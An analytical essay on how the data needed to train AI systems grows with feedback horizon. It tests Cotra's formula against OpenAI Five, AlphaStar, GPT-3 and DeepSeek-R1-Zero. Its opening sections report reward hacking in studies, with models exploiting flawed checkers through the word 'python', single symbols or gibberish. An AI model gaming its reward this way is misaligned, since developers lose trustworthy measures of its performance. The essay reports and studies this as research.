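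A checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. One group reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and their model still reached 72% on a maths benchmark, compared with 76% without the errors. Another group used a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Their model's accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% when trained with a correct checker.

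A checker can also look reliable at first and fail later in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that one fine-tuned checker tested well on fixed answers, but after about 450 training iterations, its rewards no longer matched those of a stronger judge. The model being trained had learned to get rewards for single symbols and long strings of gibberish. Training with a rule-based checker stayed stable.

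The quality of the checker can matter more than the amount of training. In medical experiments from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a weak checker peaked at 0.293 on a separate benchmark after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger checker, the model was still improving at the last measurement, when it scored 0.316.

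Several methods address the objection by keeping the final outcome in the reward. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) bases the reward for each step on the preceding steps and on whether the solution ends correctly, and reports better results than existing reward models. A fluent but wrong solution can earn high process scores, so *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts those scores according to the final result and adds them to the outcome reward.

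If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the outcome reward cancels out and only the process scores guide learning. This happens often on long, difficult tasks, so the outcome reward offers the least protection on the tasks where the model most needs intermediate feedback.

Another reply is to use exact checks where they exist. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) covers decisions governed by rules that researchers can write as code, so a program can check both the decision and the reason for it. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models on deliberately weakened checkers and used the exact checker to measure the true reward. One overly lenient checker lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, and the drop was statistically significant in most of them. This suggests that step-level feedback can be trustworthy in a field with explicit rules, but that even small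 shortcuts in the checker can harm training.

To train a model to run a company using a quick check, someone would have to establish that the check predicts results years later. This takes far fewer long-term outcomes than training on them would, since about 400 are enough to measure a checker's accuracy to within five percentage points. But the measurement can go out of date as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. If outcomes take a year to arrive, each new measurement also takes a year, so even a proxy that greatly reduces the training data needed can require slow, repeated testing.

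### Value estimates and credit for each turn

A training program can also give feedback before an attempt ends by predicting the final score. A critic, a network trained on earlier attempts, estimates the expected final score at each point, and each action gets credit for the change in that estimate. If the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after an agent runs a search, the search gets +0.2 even if the attempt later fails. The final score is still the only outside feedback, but the critic allows credit to be divided more precisely among actions.

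Language agents choose a response or tool call in each turn, and the individual tokens within it. *VETTA* (2026) trains one critic with separate outputs for turns and tokens. It gives each turn its own credit, then adds token-level corrections that average to zero within the turn. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also carries credit from turn to turn before refining it for individual tokens.

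Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, do without a critic on search tasks with known answers. After each tool call, such as a search or opening a page, a frozen copy of the original model processes the transcript so far. The program records how much probability this copy gives to the correct answer and converts it into a gap, *d*, which shrinks as the answer becomes more likely. (The gap is the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant.) The tool call gets a credit of

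log(*d* before / *d* after).

Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a reward of 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 gives only 0.02. If three calls reduce the gap from 4 to 2, leave it at 2, and then reduce it to 0.5, their rewards are 0.69, 0 and 1.39. The total is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so an agent can't earn more by adding useless calls.

A search may also find a link that helps only when the agent opens it, so the program gives each call some credit for progress over the next few calls. The totals then no longer cancel exactly. The program adds these credits to the usual outcome reward.

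With this method, Tao and colleagues raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp-Plus, a difficult search benchmark, from 7.2 to 35.6, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are relative to the models' scores before training, so they include any improvement that training on the final reward alone would have produced. They show that the complete method works, but not how much data the turn-level credit saved.

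The method also needs a correct answer to compare with, which an open-ended task like running a company doesn't have. A critic doesn't need one, but it has to learn from final scores, so it learns little until some attempts succeed.

It is unclear how well either approach would handle much longer tasks. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), researchers have tested credit methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, whereas software agents routinely take 50 to 100 turns or more and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. At that length, estimating credit for every turn takes a lot of compute and becomes statistically unreliable.

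### Expert iteration and distillation

Expert iteration applies the idea of composing short reasoning steps. A model first learns to take the short steps, such as suggesting a move in a game or the next line of an argument. A slower process then combines many steps, for example by searching through possible continuations, and reaches a better decision than the model would make in a single step. The developer trains the model to imitate that decision directly, which is called distillation, and repeats the cycle with the improved model. Cotra notes that DeepMind used essentially this approach for its game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero.

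A slow process that runs a model many times can make much better decisions than the model makes alone. Suppose a model is 99% accurate on each step of a 100-step decision. If it tries each step three times and takes the majority answer, its success rate on the whole decision rises from 37% to 97%, assuming its errors are independent. The developer can then train the model on these better decisions with feedback on every token, without waiting to see how the decisions turn out.

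The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. A model that misunderstands a step will probably misunderstand it again, and distillation would then make the mistake harder to notice. Using different models may not help much. In a result cited by Gupta and Joshi, nine leading language models acting as judges together provided only about two independent votes.

In Go, the rules determine who won, so continued play can expose a shared mistake. A business plan can't be tested this way until its results arrive. Expert iteration can therefore shorten the horizon for reasoning about a decision more easily than the horizon for finding out whether the decision was good.

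### Curricula of chained problems

Developers can also create long training tasks from short ones. *h1* does this by chaining problems from GSM8K so that each answer becomes part of the next question. In its example, the first problem is to find a babysitter's earnings, the next sets the price of a wallet at ten times that amount, and the last uses the money still needed for the wallet as the number of pages in a letter. The model gets a reward only for the final answer. Training starts with single problems and adds one to the chain at each stage.

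The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on chains of up to five problems, with 200 training steps per stage. They compared the curriculum with three alternatives that used equal compute. The table gives accuracy on unseen problems.

| Training | One problem | Chain of two | Chain of three | Chain of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
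| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

The curriculum was the only method that clearly improved results on the longest chains. Training on mixed lengths did poorly, which is surprising because in Wang and colleagues' logic puzzles, mixing depths required less training than using only the deepest puzzles. The best order of training apparently depends on the task and setup.

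The original model also solved chains of problems less often than its accuracy on single problems would suggest. It solved 82.8% of single problems, so with independent errors it should have solved about 69% of chains of two and 57% of chains of three, but it solved 35% and 20%. *h1* attributes the difference to skills that matter only in longer tasks, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

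In the paper's simplified proof, the batch size needed for direct training grows exponentially with the number of steps. With a curriculum, it grows only linearly, provided the model masters each length before moving on. Training with a reward at every step also gives linear growth. In the 40-stretch task, succeeding half the time requires getting each stretch right 98.3% of the time, so the curriculum needs a batch size proportional to 1/0.017, or about 58. Direct training from 80% reliability per stretch would need a batch size proportional to 7,500.

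Even so, total experience can grow faster than the horizon *T*. If there is a stage for every length up to *T*, and each stage takes the same number of updates, the number of stages, the batch size and the average episode length all grow in proportion to *T*, so total experience grows as *T*³. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for practical training, since developers can skip lengths, and the proof assumes that practice on shorter chains teaches none of the special skills needed at the next length.

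A curriculum can also use more computation to reduce the need for long examples. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the total number of examples fixed but replaced some of the long chains with short ones. A mild shift towards short chains produced about the same accuracy, though the model had to process more tokens in training. This makes the data easier to collect, which is useful when long examples are scarce.

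Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, the model's score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single GSM8K problems. Its score on geometry problems fell from 3.7% to 2.6%. The main limitation is that every problem in these chains has a known answer and passes a single number to the next. Few long jobs can be divided into steps like these, and a developer who chains the wrong short tasks may never train the skills needed to combine the steps of the real job.

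### Restarts from intermediate states

If a developer can save the state of a task partway through, training can start from that point instead of the beginning. An agent that starts 15 minutes before the end of a ten-hour task has to perform well for only those 15 minutes to finish it, and then gets its score. The developer can move the starting point earlier as the agent improves.

Saved states also make it possible to measure the value of a step. The program runs several continuations from just before the step and several from just after it, then compares how often each set succeeds. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) describes a family of methods that estimate process rewards this way, partly to avoid reward hacking, since they don't need a separate learned judge that a model could exploit.

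However, assessing a single ten-hour attempt by running eight continuations from the start of each of its 40 stretches would take 1,640 hours. If about half of the continuations succeed, the estimate at each point would still have a standard error of 18 percentage points, too large to reveal the effect of most individual stretches. *Attention as a Compass* criticises earlier methods for choosing their branching points and samples inefficiently, and better choices would help. But estimating credit for every part of a long task this way could easily take more time than the extra attempts it was meant to save.

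*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) uses restarts inside a learned simulator. A long simulated run collects states that the current policy is likely to reach. The method then trains the policy on short runs from those states, because short runs give less noisy gradients than long ones. On simulated control tasks, it used less data and running time than existing methods of the same kind. But the simulator's errors build up during long runs, so the collected states become less realistic.

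Only some tasks allow restarts. A developer can restore a code repository in seconds, but can't return a company's customers and competitors to an earlier state. A simulated company would allow restarts, but its results would be another proxy.

### n-step returns and subgoals

Long horizons can also make value estimates inaccurate. In temporal-difference learning, a common way to train them, the program adjusts each estimate to match the next reward plus the estimate for the following step. An error in the later estimate passes back to the earlier one, and on a long task this can happen thousands of times. An *n*-step return reduces the number of times by adding up the actual rewards over *n* steps before using an estimate. With *n* = 64, an error at the end of a 4,096-step task is passed back 64 times to reach the start, instead of 4,096 times.

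In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) compared single-step with 64-step updates on a simulated combination lock. The agent chooses between two actions at each step, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. As they lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 steps, performance fell faster with single-step updates, which also produced much larger errors in the value estimates. Using a larger network or changing other training settings gave little or no improvement.

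They also studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded actions. Their recordings came from simulated robots and contained up to a billion steps. Besides *n*-step returns, they tried a hierarchical method called SHARSA. It generates several subgoals, uses a value estimate to select the best, and has a lower-level policy imitate the recorded actions that lead to it. The table gives success rates on a button puzzle and a task with several cubes.

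| Task and method | 1 million steps | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, single-step updates | 17% | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| Puzzle, *n*-step returns | 0% | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Puzzle, SHARSA | 0% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Cubes, single-step updates | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cubes, *n*-step returns | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cubes, SHARSA | 0% | 16% | 36% | 21% |

On the puzzle, a thousand times as much data did not improve the single-step method's performance, while SHARSA came close to perfect with 10 million steps of data. This doesn't fit a rule in which a longer horizon merely multiplies the data needed, because under that rule more data should eventually have helped. However, each method had the same limited number of training updates, so the experiment can't rule out that much longer training would have worked. With only a million steps of data, the single-step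 method did best, which suggests that shortening the horizon has its own data requirements.

The cube task shows that shorter value estimates aren't always enough. Without subgoals, the policy still had to learn the right action for every combination of current state and distant goal, and it never succeeded. SHARSA sometimes succeeded but did worse with a billion steps than with 100 million.

Park and colleagues point out that *n*-step methods such as SHARSA assume that the recorded actions are nearly optimal over short stretches. If a recording contains a long detour, these methods can treat its length as the number of steps normally needed to reach the next point. The recordings also came from scripts that covered the necessary behaviour well, so the models didn't have to discover it.

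SHARSA has only two levels, and the researchers leave open how to add more in a simple way. This limit could matter a great deal for very long tasks. A year-long task with one action per second has about 32 million steps, so two equal levels would each have to handle about 5,600. Three levels would reduce this to about 320 each, but someone would have to find useful subgoals for each level.

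## Training runs before 2024: games and next-token prediction

Developers already used several of these methods in the largest training runs of 2018 to 2020. The records of those runs include a model size, an amount of experience and some kind of horizon for each system, which is enough for a first check of Cotra's formula. They also show that several figures in her report are wrong.

### OpenAI Five

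In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy a building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the game, beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the length of a typical game as about 45 minutes, more than twice Cotra's figure of 20. The system chose an action 7.5 times per second, or about 20,000 times per game. Its network had about 159 million parameters, and a separate copy controlled each of the team's five characters ("heroes").

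OpenAI trained the system on wins and losses and also rewarded smaller events, such as collecting resources. Berner and colleagues considered these extra rewards important for successful training. They measured the horizon as 1/(1 − γ) steps of 0.133 seconds each, where γ is the discount factor.

OpenAI Five's horizon changed during training, so no single figure, such as the 2 minutes in Cotra's report, describes the whole run. The researchers also took a skilled agent trained with a 3-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. It won more often as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller. So the agent could still learn from later rewards after training with a shorter horizon.

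Cotra's figure of 7,000 years of play is also too low for the agent that beat the champions, which OpenAI reported had played for about 45,000 years. The training log supports this, since about 220,000 iterations of 32 updates each, with one to three million time steps per update, come to between 30,000 and 90,000 years.

Her figure may come from a second agent, Rerun, which the researchers trained from scratch on the final version of the game and the code. Rerun used about a fifth as much compute as OpenAI Five, which would correspond to roughly 8,400 years of play, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five therefore seems to have needed much of its experience only because the researchers changed the game, the network and the training program more than twenty times during training.

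### Tactics and strategy in Dota 2

Cotra attributes the short horizon to OpenAI Five's excellent close combat, which made up for mediocre strategy and so let the system learn strategy from relatively few slow examples. Human players' comments partly support this. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles and seemed to judge very precisely when a badly wounded hero should attack. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, not much faster than the typical human visual reaction time of about 250, so its advantage in combat probably came from judgement as well as speed.

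But its strategy also improved. Early in training it put group fights ahead of gathering resources, and it couldn't recover once it fell behind. Later it concentrated resources on its strongest heroes and avoided fights when it was losing. The higher win rate with longer horizons also suggests that events several minutes ahead mattered.

OpenAI had also removed some of the strategy from the problem. It used hand-written rules to set the order in which heroes bought items and gained abilities, and it limited the system to 17 of the game's 117 heroes. In *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot*, a forum post about the 2018 version, a strong amateur player thought the restrictions avoided much of the game's long-term planning, such as choosing heroes and items to suit the opponent.

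Cotra's explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by training tactics and strategy separately. The hand-written rules make the result less encouraging for a task like running a company, because a developer can write such rules only if someone already knows a good enough strategy.

### AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player also builds an economy. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes games of about ten minutes with thousands of actions. The network had 139 million parameters but needed only 55 million of them to play. Its main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting, so the horizon by Shah's definition was the whole game.

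However, AlphaStar had learned a great deal before it received any of these rewards. It first learned to predict the actions of human players in 971,000 recorded games, which gave it feedback on every action. AlphaStar acted about once every 370 milliseconds. At that rate, the recordings would contain about 1.6 billion actions by one side, from only 18 years of play. According to DeepMind (2019), imitation taught an earlier version the basics of tactics and whole-game strategy. The later version was better than 84% of ranked human players after imitation alone, and better than 99.8% after reinforcement learning.

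In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the human games helped, using a rating scale on which a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418.

| Training method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
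| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The reinforcement learning runs here lasted at most 10 billion steps, or about 120 years of play, so an agent trained without recordings of human games might have learned the game with more training. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without them, but it had intermediate rewards and tens of thousands of years of practice.

Another experiment is relevant to Cotra's point about tactics. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. When the researchers doubled this limit, its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411, and with no limit it was 1,392. They suggest that the agent may have focused more on refining fast tactics than on learning varied strategies. If so, skills with quick feedback can hinder the learning of skills with slow feedback, as well as compensate for their absence.

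Cotra's figure of 400,000 years for AlphaStar looks at least 15 times too high, though she may have counted something else. The training program processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent over 44 days. At 370 milliseconds per step, that is about 2,200 years per agent, or 27,000 for all 12 agents that trained together. The program used each piece of data twice, so distinct play was probably about half that. As a rough check, each agent had 16,000 games running at once, which at normal speed would give about 1,900 years over 44 days.

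### A check on the number of data points

GPT-3 is a simpler case because its horizon was one token throughout pretraining. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives its size as 175 billion parameters. Cotra's formula for the number of data points, with *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8, gives

1,700 × (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.8 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹².

OpenAI used 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, about a sixth as many. The table repeats the calculation for other systems. For the game-playing agents, the last column is total playing time divided by the horizon. For both Dota agents, the assumed horizon is 180 seconds, the starting value in OpenAI's horizon experiment.

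| System | Parameters | Horizon | Data points from the formula | Data points used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1 token | 1.7 trillion | 300 billion |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 1 token | 210 billion | 300 billion |
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 1 token | 5.1 billion | 300 billion |
| OpenAI Five | 159 million | 3 minutes (assumed) | 6.2 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Rerun | 159 million | 3 minutes (assumed) | 6.2 billion | about 1.5 billion |
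| AlphaStar, one agent | 139 million | 10 minutes | 5.6 billion | 60 to 120 million |

At the assumed horizon, the formula's estimate is very close for OpenAI Five (a horizon of 12 minutes would give it only about 2 billion data points) and within a factor of six for the full-sized GPT-3. This is weak evidence for the formula, since Cotra fitted its constants to the data needs of existing networks, many of them language models, so it should be about right for such systems. With the other value of *K* implied by her work, about 40, the formula gives 40 billion data points for GPT-3 and 150 million for OpenAI Five, which are too low by factors of about 8 and 50.

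A training run can also use more or less data than it needs. OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which was about 60 times as many as the formula gives for the smallest model and too few for the largest. Rerun played better than OpenAI Five after about a fifth as much experience. Measuring a data requirement involves fixing a level of skill and finding how much training is needed to reach it, as Hilton and colleagues did in their later experiments with a simpler version of Dota 2.

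AlphaStar used 50 to 100 times fewer games than the formula gives, possibly because data needs grow more slowly than the horizon. But the gap may only reflect how much AlphaStar learned by imitation before the slow feedback began. Imitation provided more than a billion data points with a horizon of one action.

### Why these runs can't settle the proportional rule

Comparing OpenAI Five with GPT-3 removes *K* from the calculation and gives a rough value for β, the exponent in *H*^β. OpenAI Five had about 15 times as much subjective experience as GPT-3 (45,000 years against 3,000), with a horizon about 540 times as long if it was three minutes. GPT-3 had 1,100 times as many parameters, so at α = 0.8 it should have needed about 270 times as many data points. If both systems used just the data they needed, the longer horizon increased the experience required for a given model size by a factor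 of 15 × 270, or about 4,000. This gives

β = log 4,000 / log 540 ≈ 1.3,

which is somewhat faster than proportional growth. With Rerun in place of OpenAI Five, β is about 1.05.

The choice of horizon makes an even bigger difference. The assumed three minutes is how far ahead the training program counted rewards. But the program collected play in stretches of about 34 seconds, and it scored each action largely by how the network's own estimate of future reward changed over the next 20 steps or so, which is under three seconds. β is about 4 with a horizon of 20 steps and about 0.9 with the whole 45-minute game as the horizon.

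The same two runs are therefore consistent with growth that is either slower than proportional or much faster than proportional. The runs also involve different tasks, and a hard game could need more data than text for reasons unrelated to delay.

### What next-token prediction taught

Pretraining on text showed that a model can learn some long-range patterns without long-range feedback. Cotra points out that a model can pick up grammar and common phrases from neighbouring words, but that language modelling also includes patterns that hold over much longer stretches, such as the names and descriptions of characters in a novel. If a story mentions a woman's green eyes and returns to them several pages later, the model has to use the earlier passage to predict the word "green" the second time. It still gets feedback as soon as it makes that prediction.

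Tokens that depend on something several pages back are much rarer than tokens that depend on ordinary grammar. If they make up one token in 10,000, then 300 billion tokens contain 30 million examples. The model gets this practice without extra training data, but it gets far more practice at choosing the right verb ending. Cotra therefore expected language models to make more errors of consistency across a long story than errors of grammar. GPT-3 also couldn't use anything more than 2,048 tokens back, so its training gave it no direct practice at connecting the start of a novel with the end.

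These results show that some skills involving long stretches of time can be learned without equally slow feedback. AlphaStar's imitation stage is perhaps the clearer example, because feedback on single actions taught AlphaStar enough strategy to beat most human players over a whole game. Both results are consistent with the proportional rule, which concerns how much data training requires when feedback is slow. Developers can sometimes use less data by training on faster feedback.

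Models trained on human data can learn long-horizon skills from short-horizon feedback partly because people have already done the slow trial and error. StarCraft players learned which openings work by winning and losing many games, and their recorded actions reflect those lessons. A manager's memoir may contain conclusions that took twenty years to reach, and a language model can learn to predict them one token at a time. But the model's score depends only on how well it predicts what the manager wrote, so if the manager drew the wrong conclusion, pretraining rewards the model for repeating it. If nobody wrote the lesson down, the model has to infer it from other evidence or learn it some other way.

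GPT-3 was trained on far more text about almost every topic than any person has read, yet in 2020 Cotra judged it much less useful than a person for nearly all language-based jobs. Its size could explain part of that gap, since Cotra estimated that a transformative model would have well over a thousand times as many parameters. The runs of this period don't show whether a larger model would have closed the gap through prediction alone, or how much slow feedback it would have needed afterwards. In StarCraft, imitation brought AlphaStar past 84% of players, but DeepMind still used at least a thousand years of play per agent to get it past nearly all the rest.

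## Reasoning models since 2024: episode length and data cost

DeepMind trained AlphaStar first by imitation and then with delayed rewards, and language-model developers now do the same. In September 2024, OpenAI announced its first "reasoning model", o1. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A single reward covers thousands of tokens, so these training runs give some idea of how much more data a model needs when feedback comes thousands of times less often than in pretraining.

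### One training step

A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used it to train a model called R1-Zero, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes that run in unusual detail. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 in total. A program compared final maths results with a reference answer, ran code against test cases, and gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model also received a separate reward for putting its reasoning and final answer in their assigned places, but no reward for the content of the reasoning.

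If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update applies this score to every token of the answer, so if a right answer contains a mistake that the model corrected 3,000 tokens later, the mistake gets the same credit as the correction. The program also limits how much one update can change the model, and penalises drift from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

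The group average replaces a critic. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using one. A critic is usually about as large as the model, and it has to predict the result from a half-finished answer, which is hard when the model may later revise what it has written. Using the group average instead requires many answers per question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The exact group size seems to matter little. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried 8 to 32 answers per question while keeping the total number of answers fixed, and the results hardly changed.

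### The length of an episode in subjective time

A 10,000-token answer contains about 7,500 words, which is 36 subjective minutes at 3.5 words per second, or 53 minutes at the rate Cotra used for GPT-3. Both figures are near the bottom of the medium band, which runs from 17 minutes to 12 days. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's answers at 32,768 tokens (about two hours) for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 (about four hours) after that. An answer would need about 150,000 tokens to reach the band's median of 8.8 hours.

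Developers capped these lengths but did not otherwise set them. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training because longer reasoning earned more reward. When DeepSeek doubled the cap, answer length and the model's scores both jumped. The run therefore worked as a kind of curriculum, with a horizon that started at a minute or two and lengthened as the model improved.

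### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Cotra's formula

R1-Zero's training lasted 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million answers. (The number of different questions is less clear. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 1.6 passes through the training set, which implies about 208,000 questions, but lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions. The number of answers is the same either way.)

The underlying network, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. With the active parameters, Cotra's formula gives

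1,700 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰)^0.8 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹¹ data points,

and with all the parameters it gives ten times as many. The table uses the smaller figure and assumes an average answer of 10,000 tokens. That is probably too long, given how short the early answers were.

| | Data points | Tokens per data point | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 14.8 trillion | 1 | 14.8 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.3 million | 10,000 | 53 billion |
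| Formula with *K* = 1,700 | 480 billion | 10,000 | 4,800 trillion |
| Formula with *K* = 40 | 11 billion | 10,000 | 110 trillion |

DeepSeek used about 90,000 times fewer episodes than the formula gives with *K* = 1,700, and about 2,100 times fewer than it gives with *K* = 40. The training took less than 1% as much text as pretraining, whereas a forecaster who applied the formula directly to "hard maths, scored only on the final answer" would have expected it to take over 300 times as much as pretraining.

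### What the gap says about the proportional rule

The gap refutes one reading of the formula, in which any skill with feedback every 36 minutes requires *K* × *P*^α episodes, whatever the model has already learned. In Cotra's own reading, *H* is the average over all the training data. Pretraining and reinforcement learning together then have an average horizon of 1.004 tokens, and the 14.8 trillion data points are about 30 times as many as the formula requires. The gap doesn't refute this reading, but under it the formula doesn't predict how much reinforcement learning the model needed.

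There is good reason to think that pretraining had already supplied most of the data the model needed. The model scored 15.6% on AIME 2024 before any reinforcement learning and 77.9% by the end. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, another set of competition problems, its score rose from about 55% to 90%. Its pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

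In a smaller run, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, for 90 reinforcement learning steps with 64 problems each and 8 answers per problem. That is 46,080 answers, whereas the formula with *K* = 1,700 gives 220 billion. But Microsoft had first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, which provided feedback on every token, so part of the data requirement had been met in OpenAI's training run.

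None of this shows how the amount of data needed would grow with the horizon for a model without pretraining. To test that, DeepSeek would have needed to train a randomly initialized copy of the network on the same problems, and that copy would almost never have produced a right answer to learn from. The proportional rule may well hold for models without pretraining, but a forecast depends more on how far pretraining's reduction in the data needed extends to longer horizons.

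DeepSeek's programming results suggest that time spent waiting for tests, which Cotra's formula leaves out, can limit reinforcement learning. Large-scale reinforcement learning was impractical for software engineering because the tests took too long to run. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the final R1 model solved 49.2%, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. In competitive programming, where checking is quick, the rating rose from 1,134 for V3 to 2,029 for R1.

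### New skills or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches new skills or makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the pretrained model can already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picks out and strengthens the good ones. Khatri and colleagues describe evidence that training can teach new skills from ProRL, an experiment in which about 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model solution strategies it previously lacked.

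The dispute affects data cost mainly through the pass rate. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one success. At a pass rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% do, so the model has to write almost 60 times as many answers for each group it can learn from. If reinforcement learning only sharpens existing skills, then five million episodes is the amount needed for tasks already within the pretrained model's reach, and tasks beyond it could need vastly more. If it builds new skills, practice on easier problems can raise the pass rate on harder ones, and those may also need relatively few episodes.

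R1-Zero visibly learned fairly general behaviour. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares an Anthropic model with the reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. The reasoning model did somewhat better with the same number of tokens, but most of the gain came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many. Learning to check one's work and carry on takes far less information than learning mathematics. That fits the sharpening view, at least for the first reasoning models, and would help explain why so few episodes were enough.

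### The growing share of training compute

The first reasoning models needed little compute beyond pretraining, but the amount grew quickly. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute. Epoch AI thinks this figure almost certainly refers to the reinforcement learning stage. The table gives reinforcement learning's share of compute for four models, using estimates by Epoch AI, Khatri and colleagues, and Ord.

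| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | not published | roughly 100% |

The figure for Grok 4 comes from a chart in xAI's launch video. Because these shares differ so much among capable models, it is hard to infer the amount of reinforcement learning from a model's test scores, as Epoch AI also warns. Nvidia and Microsoft both started from reasoning generated by other models.

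Epoch AI cites a much higher estimate for R1, about 20% of pretraining, based on 2 trillion generated tokens. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1-Zero could not have generated that many, because 2 trillion tokens over 5.3 million answers would average about 376,000 per answer, nearly six times the highest cap on answer length. The final R1 model took less than half as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero.

Even 3.75% is higher than the token counts would imply, since R1-Zero's 53 billion tokens are equal to only 0.36% of the pretraining text. Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token, because the model first writes the answer and then trains on it, but by the usual rules of thumb this only raises the share of FLOP to about 0.5%. Idle hardware probably explains the rest of the difference, since chips do much less work per second when a model writes one token at a time than when it trains on finished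 text. Slow feedback can therefore add more to chip time than to FLOP.

This growth can't continue at the same speed. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning, growing tenfold every few months, to reach the size of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. Suitable problems could also run out, and it was unclear how well the training would carry over to work that is harder to check.

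### Returns on more reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance rises with reinforcement learning compute. They found that the pass rate *R* on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute used so far, and *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. *B* sets how steep the curve is. For their best method it was about 2, so the model makes 80% of its gain by 2 × *C*ₘ, 90% by 3 × *C*ₘ and 99% by about 10 × *C*ₘ. In the longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve they had fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

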